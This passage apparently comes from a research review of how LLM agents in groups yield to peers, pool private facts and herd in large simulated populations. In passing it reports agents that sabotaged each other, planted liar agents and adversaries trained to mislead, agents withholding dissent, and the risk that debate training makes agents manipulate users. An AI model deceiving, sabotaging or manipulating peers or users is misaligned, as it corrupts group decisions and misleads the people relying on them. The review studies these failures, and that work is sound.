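Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at how the trained 8B model decided when to switch answers. The probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the alternative predicted about 96% of its decisions. How confident the colleague sounded had no clear effect. The model had apparently learned to pick whichever answer it found more plausible, which works because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. But this doesn't protect the model from a wrong answer that it finds plausible. If Agent 3 finds Wednesday more plausible than Monday, this kind of training could make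 it hold to Wednesday more firmly.

In teams, the main benefit of balanced training was that accuracy depended less on which model spoke first. When an untrained 70B model discussed trivia with the weaker 8B model, the first speaker was also the first to read the other's answer. If the 70B model went first, the weaker model tended to lower its accuracy. Balanced training of the 70B model removed most of this effect and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%, though when the 70B model went first, the team still did slightly worse than that model alone. On questions that required several steps of common-sense reasoning, the trained team reached about 78% in either order, while the untrained team reached 78.5% in its better order and 73.2% in its worse one.

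### Rewarding right answers among unreliable peers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose in advance which replies the models should prefer. A simpler approach is to show a model its peers' answers, reward it only for answering correctly, and leave it to learn when to rely on them. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated quiz called KAIROS. The five models tested were small ones from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, now at least two generations behind.

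In the quiz, the model first answers a question alone. It then sees the same question with answers from three to six invented players and a record of how those players answered four earlier questions. The researchers write the players' answers based on the model's own answer. Some players support the model's answer, and others oppose it with one that is easy or hard to handle. If the model is right, a hard opponent picks the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible. If the model is wrong, an easy opponent gives the right answer, and a hard one gives a different wrong answer.

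KAIROS reports resistance, the share of initially right answers that the model keeps, and utility, the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. In the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, resistance is $1-a$ and utility is $c$.

Qwen2.5-14B yielded more to players with a higher "trust level", which in this quiz is how often a player's past answers matched the model's own, regardless of whether they were right. It kept 67.5% of its right answers against hard opponents that had never agreed with it, but only 54.0% against those that had always agreed. When easy opponents had the right answer, going from no past agreement to full agreement raised the share of errors it corrected from 67.1% to 72.5%. A history of agreement thus made the model more likely both to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones, but the first effect was larger. Copies of one model often agree with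 each other, so they may come to trust each other because of that agreement rather than accuracy.

Song and colleagues compared several remedies. Telling the models to be confident and evaluate their peers critically gave an average accuracy of 52.4% with peers present, about the same as without the instruction. Training the models to reproduce the right answers lowered accuracy to about 45%. The trained models corrected more of their errors, but their resistance, the rate at which they kept right answers, fell by about 16 points. They seem to have learned to follow their peers. For instance, when easy opponents supplied the right answer, the small Llama model corrected its errors 94.5% of the time, up from 44.1% before training. Other Llama models did worse with hard opponents.

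The best results came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Training with peers present and a reward for correct answers raised average accuracy to 65.6% when the model answered alone and 60.7% when it answered with peers. An extra reward for inner debate between contrasting "voices" gave no further improvement. This suggests that rewarding the form of disagreement is less useful than rewarding accuracy, though the disagreement here was only within one model.

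After this training, the models still yielded when it was beneficial. Resistance ended up within a point of its original level, and the models corrected more of their errors than before. Even against hard opponents, which never supplied the right answer, Qwen2.5-14B's correction rate rose from 13.9% to 16.7%. Part of the improvement must therefore come from being better at the questions, not from listening to peers.

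The study contradicts itself on whether training made the models more robust to pressure. Its abstract says that the best method made them less robust than untrained models, while its introduction says they stayed robust. The study's averages fit the introduction better. With peers, the untrained models lost 7.7% of their accuracy and the models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.3%. With the best method, the average loss across the four types of question shrank in four of the five models. It grew in the smallest Qwen model, which before training had done slightly better with peers than without them.

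Training a model among peers greatly reduced the accuracy it lost when working with them. On one set of reasoning problems, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained alone scored 83.5% alone and 65.3% with peers. The same model trained among peers scored 76.7% alone and 74.3% with peers. A developer who tested only single agents would choose the first model, even though it performs worse in a group.

### Partners that mislead, and separate critics

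*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) replaces invented players, which don't adapt, with an adversary that learns. Pairs of agents solve school arithmetic problems over three rounds, and during training the adversary tries to minimize an agent's reward by misleading it. The agents consequently earn less during training than agents that practice with cooperative partners, but they do better with new partners afterwards.

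That is useful for agents that will work with other companies' agents, but it doesn't show whether they still accept good corrections, because an agent could also become reliable with unfamiliar partners by ignoring them. Accuracy with unfamiliar partners combines resistance and openness in one number, and experiments that report them separately show that the two can behave very differently. The models were also very small, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the largest model in the persuasion experiment had 70 billion.

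*MADA-RL* (2026) instead divides the work between generators, which only write first answers, and critics, which read those answers and write revised ones. Training gives the critics credit by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, a counterfactual comparison. Generators can stay fully independent because they never revise, and critics have no earlier answer of their own to defend. This avoids part of the problem of teaching one agent when to hold firm and when to yield, but the critics still have to tell good answers from bad ones.

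Training an agent to discuss problems with others may also make it more persuasive. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains reasoning models to compare competing solutions and correct errors with the help of peers. It warns that more coherent debaters could amplify biased arguments, overstate their confidence or manipulate users. This risk grows if training rewards an agent for persuading others, and it is one reason to check how training affects the other agents it works with as well as the agent itself.

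### Choosing whom each agent reads

Researchers can also change who yields to whom without changing the models. In DEAR, a system from *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), two small trained controllers manage a discussion between ordinary language models. After each round, one controller selects whose responses each agent will see next, and the other sets how random each agent's next response will be.

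The controllers never see whether an answer is right. They work from how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, on a scale from 0 to 1. DEAR turns these similarities into a tendency to consult each colleague and a degree of uncertainty. If agent $i$ has similarity $e_{ij}$ with agent $j$, and there are $V$ agents, then

$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}.$$

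In a group of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the other two would have consultation tendencies of 0.21 and 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.70. The controllers learn by trial and error how to use these numbers, and they are rewarded only at the end, if the group's final answer is right.

Wu and colleagues measured good and bad yielding separately, in groups of three agents running on Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often an agent that disagreed with the other two switched to their shared answer.

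| Questions | Lone agent right, ordinary discussion | Lone agent right, DEAR | Lone agent wrong and majority right, ordinary discussion | Lone agent wrong and majority right, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 43% | 13% | 65% | 84% |
| Competition mathematics | 51% | 18% | 74% | 83% |
| School science | 23% | 14% | 75% | 95% |
| Common misconceptions | 42% | 18% | 79% | 87% |

Harmful yielding fell and beneficial yielding rose on all four sets of questions. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 76.3% to 85.0%, compared with 74.0% for a simple majority vote. These results, like those from balanced training, count against the idea that the two kinds of yielding must rise and fall together.

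It isn't clear how the controllers do this, since a lone agent is in the minority whether it is right or wrong. Similarity of reasoning might help if, for instance, agents tend to reach a right answer by similar routes and wrong answers by different ones. The percentages may also rest on few cases. More than nine in ten answers on school arithmetic were right, so a lone right agent can't often have faced two wrong ones.

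Both rates are also limited to a lone agent facing a majority. They leave out Agents 3, 4 and 5 in the database case, who are in a wrong majority and need to learn from the minority. Wu and colleagues reproduce one discussion in which this happens. The question gave a physics formula containing the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$ and asked how many loops the corresponding diagram had. One agent correctly answered three, and two answered six because of the exponent. The controller kept the correct agent from seeing the other two for a round, but let them read its answer. One of them then worked out that each loop contributes a factor of $1/(4\pi)^2$ and changed its answer to three. The other agent switched to three a round later, after reading that derivation.

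In this example, an instruction to the whole group could not have protected the correct agent from the majority while also exposing the wrong agents to the correct one. Because the researchers chose the example, it doesn't show how often DEAR rescues a correct minority.

DEAR also helped newer models, though the tests were small. Three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 60.0% to 76.7% on 30 competition problems, a difference of five problems. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the same model went from 76% to 82%.

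All of these training methods depend on questions with known answers, but agents at work often face questions that have none yet. It therefore matters how well the training carries over to other kinds of question, which DEAR partly tests. With GPT-4o-mini, agents in ordinary discussion answered 72.0% of the questions about common misconceptions correctly. Controllers trained on school science raised this to 83.5%, and controllers trained only on school arithmetic raised it to 76.0%.

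## Tests with lying sources and with facts only one agent holds

In most of the experiments so far, every agent read the same question and honestly gave its answer. In real work, agents often depend on information that only another agent has seen. Suppose only Agent 1 in the database case had read the log showing that Tuesday's copy is unreadable. The other four would have good reason to answer Wednesday. Agent 1 would have to mention the log and be believed, but an agent lying about the log would sound the same.

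Anthropic tested both situations in its August 2026 report, which also describes the agents that sabotaged each other over a shared program. The report names only Anthropic's own Claude models in these tests.

### A scout that lies

In one experiment, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlap. Three scouts are honest, and one lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but eventually a false report will contradict an honest one.

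Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted the liar. In an invented example, two honest scouts report traffic moving at 30 miles per hour on the coast road, the liar reports 60, and traffic on the inland road moves at 35. "Trust everyone" averages the three coast road reports to 40 and chooses that road, while "learn who lies" chooses the inland road.

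Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing who lies. Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

A listener that distrusted all four scouts would have to guess, so general suspicion doesn't help in this test. The scouts also never argue with the listener, and a liar that defended its reports might do more damage.

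### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic's other experiment uses hidden profiles, as Schulz-Hardt's study of job candidates did. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985, in a study where groups of students chose among candidates for student body president. One candidate had the most good qualities overall, but each student read about only some of those qualities, so another candidate looked better. The groups could have found the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but they mostly chose someone else. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which such groups found the right answer less often than groups whose members had all the information.

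In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Four voters tossing coins would give it a majority 31% of the time, so none of the other models did much better than chance, and at least one did much worse.

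These scores don't show whether the agents with the decisive facts kept quiet or the others ignored them. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) examines this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents act as community leaders who must choose whether to evacuate a village to North Hill, West City or East Town. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the driveway to North Hill, which makes the two towns look better. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that together reveal a fire in the tunnel to East Town. The villagers should walk up North Hill, but no agent can work this out alone.

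Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Li and colleagues then changed how the discussion ran on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarizes the disclosed facts each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighs the evidence before voting | 80% | 73% |
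| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 93% | 98% |

Once the agents had shared their facts, they believed one another and drew the right conclusion. A failure to share facts, rather than distrust, held these groups back. The agents didn't know that their colleagues had read different facts, and an agent that thinks everyone has the same briefing has little reason to repeat it.

Asking for facts worked better than adding opposition. On a smaller set of tasks, telling one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

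The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, some of them much newer. In each round, they asked every agent for a public answer and a private one that nobody else would see. They say an agent is withholding when it privately disagrees with the majority but publicly gives the majority's answer.

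Their mathematical model predicts how much withholding a team can survive. Let $c$ be the chance that a disagreeing agent withholds, and $a$ the chance that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer privately. Let $\gamma$ be how much more often agents that reconsider after seeing open dissent move toward the right answer than away from it. A small correct minority then grows only if $(1-c)\gamma$ is greater than $ca$, which means that $c$ must stay below

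$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the minority can win as long as agents withhold less than about 55% of the time.

As predicted, teams generally gained less from discussion the more their withholding exceeded their own threshold, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but still gained little. Their private answers tended to move to the majority's side, and they mostly shared facts that supported their own answer. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive facts and gained more. When the researchers made agents always state their private answers, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, benefited noticeably. An agent can therefore be open about its answer without sharing the facts that would help the group.

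A fact that only one agent holds may also get too little weight after that agent shares it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) labeled facts with the names of the agents that held them, and the model making the decision gave more weight to facts that more agents held. Human groups have a similar bias.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

Even facts that agents have stated can drop out of a discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, traced this with a method called DelibTrace, using 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas. They split each story into short facts and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, wrote a paragraph, and rewrote it three times after reading other agents' paragraphs. They counted a fact as retained if at least one agent's paragraph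 still expressed it.

Discussion between GPT-4.1 agents erased up to 72% of the critical facts in the news stories. Gemini 3 agents lost 35% to 38%, and Qwen 3.5 agents lost 28% to 30%. Some loss is normal when a writer condenses a text, but GPT-4.1 agents lost only 19% when they rewrote their paragraphs without reading anyone else's, compared with 68% when every agent read all the others'.

The design probably exaggerates the problem. In later rounds, the agents saw the previous paragraphs but not their original facts, so they could not recover a fact that everyone had left out. Agents that can reopen their files have a chance to do so.

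Agents told to stick to their original view kept their different positions but preserved hardly any more facts than other agents, so a group can evidently keep disagreeing while losing the facts behind the disagreement.

Wan and colleagues also gave one agent a piece of misinformation based on the news story. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, even though the honest agents together held the facts needed to refute it. GPT-4.1 identified all of these falsehoods when given the whole story.

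### The argument against a single setting for trust

Anthropic concludes from its two experiments that "turning a simple dial" to fix one problem would make the other worse. An agent that trusts its colleagues less is harder to deceive but also less likely to believe the one colleague who knows something decisive. Trust should therefore depend on the source and the evidence. Anthropic compares this with human institutions, where courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages lying. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

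The two experiments don't demonstrate the trade-off, though the argument for it is plausible. Mythos 5 did best in both, so the stronger model had less of both weaknesses. To test for a trade-off, Anthropic would have had to make the same model more suspicious and run both tests again. If Anthropic's hidden-profile groups failed, like Li's, because agents stayed silent, more trust wouldn't have helped them.

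A listener could also do well in both tests by rejecting reports that are contradicted and accepting those that are merely unconfirmed. This could work because the lying scout contradicts what other scouts have seen, while an agent with a private fact usually adds something the others haven't seen. The rule fails when a liar invents something that only the liar could have seen, because the listener can't tell that lie from a decisive fact that only one agent holds.

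In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) created that situation with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. Five agents each saw part of a story in which people move an object from place to place, and had to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When an agent that had seen the last move lied, for instance by inventing a further move, a majority found it in only 14.2%. Some of this drop may have come from losing the liar's true evidence rather than from believing the lie. The models also ran with little or no reasoning.

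Grok-4.5 had the best result with honest agents and the worst with a liar. This resembles the trade-off Anthropic describes, although Grok's agents didn't believe the lie more often than other models' agents did. They more often answered that they didn't know, which may be the right response when the evidence conflicts. Yan and colleagues also tried adding observers with no evidence of their own, which reduced how often the majority was wrong but didn't increase how often it was right.

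### Suspicion and discernment within one model

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured an agent's general readiness to yield separately from its ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. The challenges came from simulated users, not other agents. Let $H$ be the share of challenges the agent accepts when the user is right, and $F$ the share it accepts when the user is wrong. Then

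$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher $d'$ means better discernment, and a higher $b$ means more reluctance to yield.

An agent that accepts 90% of right challenges and 50% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 1.28. If greater suspicion lowers these rates to 50% and 10%, the agent accepts fewer wrong challenges but rejects more right ones, and its $d'$ is still 1.28. To accept 90% of right challenges and only 10% of wrong ones, it would need a $d'$ of 2.56.

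Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up when they checked it. When users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B had given in to 97% of wrong users and now gave in to 11%. But it also accepted only 38% of right corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna likewise became more reluctant to yield without becoming more discerning. This is the dial that Anthropic warns about, and here it operates within a single model. (Llama's discernment did improve somewhat, but its starting point is hard to measure because it had yielded to nearly everyone.)

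Discernment varied considerably between models. The two GPT-6 models had a $d'$ of 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Training can also raise discernment. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B balanced training, its $d'$ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 by the same formula. At a given level of discernment, a model can reduce one error only by increasing the other, but a more discerning model can reduce both. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 are consistent with this, though they don't test it.

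Teams that simply compromise can struggle to make full use of an expert without becoming easier to mislead. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when they knew who the expert was, because they blended the expert's view with everyone else's. This blending also protected the teams from members trying to mislead them.

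### Trust based on a track record

One way to make trust depend on the source is to show agents how their peers have done before. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave agents a record of four peers' answers to five earlier questions. Small models mostly ignored this record when they saw it together with the new question, even after training. So the researchers split the task in two. The agent first studied only the record and wrote down which peer seemed most reliable. It was then given these notes and the peers' responses and answered the new question.

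In the hardest version, one peer was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers with subtly flawed reasoning, so an agent could not do well just by trusting or distrusting all of them. On 90 academic questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.8% alone and the same when it saw the peers' reasoning but not their record. With the two-step method, it scored 97.8% to 98.9%. GPT-5.2 gained less, going from 82.2% with the peers' reasoning alone to 87.8% with the two-step method.

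Relying on a peer's track record can lead to errors when a usually reliable peer is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable peer give a wrong answer and an unreliable one give the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A dishonest agent could exploit this by being honest until a lie mattered. Groups that meet only once have no track record to use.

Agents can avoid some of these problems by checking the evidence, and Basta and colleagues suggest giving them the means to verify what others tell them. In the database case, Agent 1 could attach the log instead of describing it. The other agents could then see that Tuesday's copy is unreadable without having to decide how far to trust Agent 1.

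## Simulations of large populations of agents

Researchers simulate large populations of agents to find out whether a mild tendency to follow others, which might do little harm in one exchange, can lead a whole group to a choice that few of its members would have made alone. Agents in a small team can ask to see the log, but an agent in a population of hundreds may see only a tally of what the others have chosen.

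### Songs that win because they are ahead

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment known as Music Lab. They opened several copies of an online music market where visitors could listen to the same 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In one copy, visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. In eight others, they saw how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because a song that happened to get an early lead tended to keep gaining. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

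In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and gave the agents lyrics instead of audio. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four songs from the list of titles, read their lyrics, and said which ones it would recommend.

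For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing how many recommendations each title had. In 16 more worlds, each with 720 agents, the agents saw the recommendation counts so far. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended titles first (strong influence). The simulations used 168,480 agents across all models.

To measure how far the counts pulled a population away from its independent judgment, the researchers compared each song's share of the recommendations, $p_i$, with its share in the world without counts, $q_i$:

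$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the shares are identical. On average it was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios overstate how many more recommendations moved. In a market with two equally appealing songs, a 70–30 split gives 0.08 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37, so moving twice as many recommendations more than quadruples the divergence.

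Early choices strongly influenced later ones. The table shows the correlation between a song's popularity and its appeal in the independent world, and between the choices of the first 30 agents and those of later agents. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population | Influence | Popularity and independent appeal | Later choices and first 30 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
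| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Models that reason before answering | Weak | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Models that reason before answering | Strong | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal barely predicted their popularity (0.118).

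People's early mistakes also tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with counts, downloads followed the songs' appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the models, downloads followed appeal more closely over time in some worlds and less closely in others, and under strong influence the average change was about zero. The models' early mistakes might still have faded in a longer run.

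More capable models were less susceptible to the counts. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence was −0.85, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. But more capable models didn't reliably recover from a bad start.

Some of the herding probably came from the limit of four songs. An agent can't recommend a song it never opens, so the counts influenced which songs agents opened as well as how they judged them. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open twelve songs, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. A team that lets popularity decide which proposals anyone reads may have the same problem, and reading more proposals is a fairly easy remedy.

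The comparison with people is only rough. People heard different songs from the agents, downloaded them for their own use instead of recommending them, and decided for themselves how many to try. Under weak influence, people saw a grid instead of the list shown to agents. People also favored titles near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most of the models hardly did, so part of the human response to the popularity ranking may have been to position. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark. No song is the correct choice, so diverging from independent judgment isn't necessarily an error.

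### How a group gets trapped against its own leaning

Unlike participants in Music Lab, who never take back a choice, the agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) can keep changing their minds. Fifty copies of a model each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees the opinions of all the others and says which of the two it supports. The researchers ran the simulation with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from renewable energy versus fossil fuels to pizza versus pasta.

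Let $m$ be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, so that $m$ is 1 if everyone holds A, −1 if everyone holds B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose A fitted the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh[b(m+h)]+1\big).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number $b$ is the strength of majority-following, and an agent with $b=0$ chooses at random. The number $h$ is the model's own leaning, positive if it favors A. An agent is equally likely to choose A or B when $m=-h$, so a model with a leaning of 0.2 reaches that point when the majority for B is 60–40.

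In a large group, the balance stops changing when the agents' choices reproduce the balance they see. Since the average choice is $2P(m)-1$, this means

$$m = \tanh[b(m+h)].$$

If $b$ is 1 or less, the equation has a single solution, and the group always ends up on the side of its leaning. If $b$ is above 1 and the leaning is weak, there is also a stable solution on the opposite side. As the leaning grows, that solution gets closer to an unstable one and finally merges with it. At that point the curve on the right just touches the line $m$, so its slope, $b(1-m^2)$, equals 1. Solving for $m$ and putting the result back into the equation gives the largest leaning at which the trap exists:

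$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{b}} - \tfrac{1}{b}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{b}}.$$

For $b=2$, the square root is 0.707 and its inverse tanh is 0.881, so $h_c = 0.707 - 0.441$, or about 0.27.

With $b=2$ and $h=0.2$, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% of its members on A. But if more than about 71% of the agents start on B, the group settles with 94% on B. It stays there because each agent that reconsiders sees an overwhelming majority for B and usually goes along with it. With $h=0.3$, even a group that starts unanimously on B would drift to A.

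The boundary predicted the simulation results well. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the trap region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which follow majorities less strongly, had fewer pairs in the region. Gemma 3 27B normally settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% of agents started on "biological sex classification", it stayed there in nearly every run. On renewable energy, it returned to its usual view regardless of how many agents started on each side.

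De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped groups "misaligned", meaning only that each group holds the opposite of the view it would reach from an even split. The view it is stuck on may be harmless or even better, for example if a group that usually prefers pizza settles on pasta.

### More agents, different preferences

A group can lean differently from its individual members. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that meet in random pairs and each say one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate thousands of agents with less compute, the researchers recorded the probability that each of four models would choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

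Interaction amplified some preferences and created others. Individual GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand every time. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

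A small group can agree on either word because a few lucky matches at the start are enough to decide the outcome. In a large group, the luck averages out and the outcome depends on how agents respond to their histories, which may favor a different word from their first choice. For "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly the same preference, but two settled on "her" and two on "his".

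Larger groups of Flint's agents became more predictable, while Hashemi's populations of 720 agents were highly unpredictable. This is probably because Flint's agents keep meeting and forget anything older than five meetings, whereas in Hashemi's worlds each agent acts once and its recommendation counts forever, so chance differences among the first few recommendations have a lasting effect.

Agents should also conform in Flint's game, because they earn points by matching. Their agreement is a success, and the only concern is which word they agree on.

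### Predicting a group from one of its members

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies much the same mathematics to discussions of the kind Du and colleagues introduced. Its measure of how strongly agents follow the majority is $\lambda z/T$, where $\lambda$ is the weight an agent gives to each colleague, $z$ is the number of colleagues it sees, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A weak shared bias can take over the group once this ratio passes roughly 1, although in small groups the change is gradual. If $\lambda$ is 0.15 and $T$ is 1, showing each agent four colleagues instead of nine lowers the ratio from 1.35 to 0.6, which is below the threshold. Bertalanič and Fortuna's convergence model predicts that showing agents fewer colleagues only delays convergence, but in that model no agent ever leaves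 the majority.

In one of Okawa's tests, GPT-4.1 Nano agents discussed which stocks to buy. At low temperatures, their initial preference for American companies became a consensus within a round or two, and their portfolios earned less. Mixing agents with different temperatures reduced the bias and improved returns. Mixing different models also weakened biased agreement in a simpler task.

It's less clear that temperature is a dependable control. De Marzo's curves barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, and lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made little difference in Hashemi's experiment. Randomness weakens agreement on good answers as well as bad ones. Some agreement also isn't due to influence. On a task about gender stereotypes, Okawa's estimates of $\lambda$ for the GPT models were negative, so any agreement among those agents probably came from a shared leaning.

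De Marzo's curve comes from asking single agents how they respond to invented groups, which suggests that a developer could forecast a population's behavior without simulating the whole population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this with networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent runs on a small Mistral model and is told how many of the accounts it follows support the post. The researchers first asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts $k$ and number of sharing contacts $m$ (a count here, unlike in De Marzo's equation). This gave the probability of sharing, $f(m,k)$.

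An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the chance that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-f(j,k)\big).$$

For example, if the probabilities at the first three exposures were 10%, 20% and 30%, the agent would have about a 50% chance of sharing by the third. Baumann and Starnini used such probabilities to closely predict how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade.

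The predictions failed when they used only the fraction of contacts that had shared a post. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but they did 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A test that shows an agent one fixed group of colleagues may therefore be of little use for predicting how it behaves in a group of another size.

The success is partly due to the experiment's design, since the agents saw only the post and the two counts. The experiment covered one model, one prompt and four posts, and took about two million queries per post. Studying agents that remember earlier exchanges and read each other's arguments would require far more measurements.

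### Stubborn members as anchors and as attackers

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, one completely stubborn agent that can reach everyone eventually wins over the whole group if nobody else is stubborn. By contrast, agents that follow majorities mostly ignore a stubborn minority until it reaches a certain size, and then adopt its view all at once.

De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the question about gender, the group adopted the stubborn agents' view and kept it after they were removed. On renewable energy, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents, but the group returned to its old view after their removal. Thirty-five is a large number relative to 50, but for some opinion pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

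How many it takes depends heavily on whether they push with the group's leaning or against it. With $z$ stubborn agents for every ordinary one, all on side $s$ (1 for A, −1 for B), the balance that ordinary agents see changes from $m$ to

$$\frac{m+zs}{1+z}.$$

In the case above, with $b=2$ and $h=0.2$, moving a group from A to B takes about 40 stubborn supporters of B for every 100 ordinary agents, while moving it from B to A takes only about 4 stubborn supporters of A. A few stubborn members can therefore keep a group on its usual view. This is useful if the usual view is right, but in the database case most agents lean toward Wednesday, so moving a group to Monday would take many more stubborn agents than moving it to Wednesday.

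The position of stubborn agents in a network also affects how many are needed to change a convention. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran the word game on networks of 10,000 agents and looked for the smallest share of stubborn agents that overturned an established word at least half the time. On the most uneven network, the median was 3% if the stubborn agents had the most contacts, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. (An experiment with human groups found a threshold of 25%.) Thresholds varied enormously across conditions. Between 1 and 32 stubborn agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn some of Llama's weaker conventions, while 27 of the conditions tested required at least 95% of the population.

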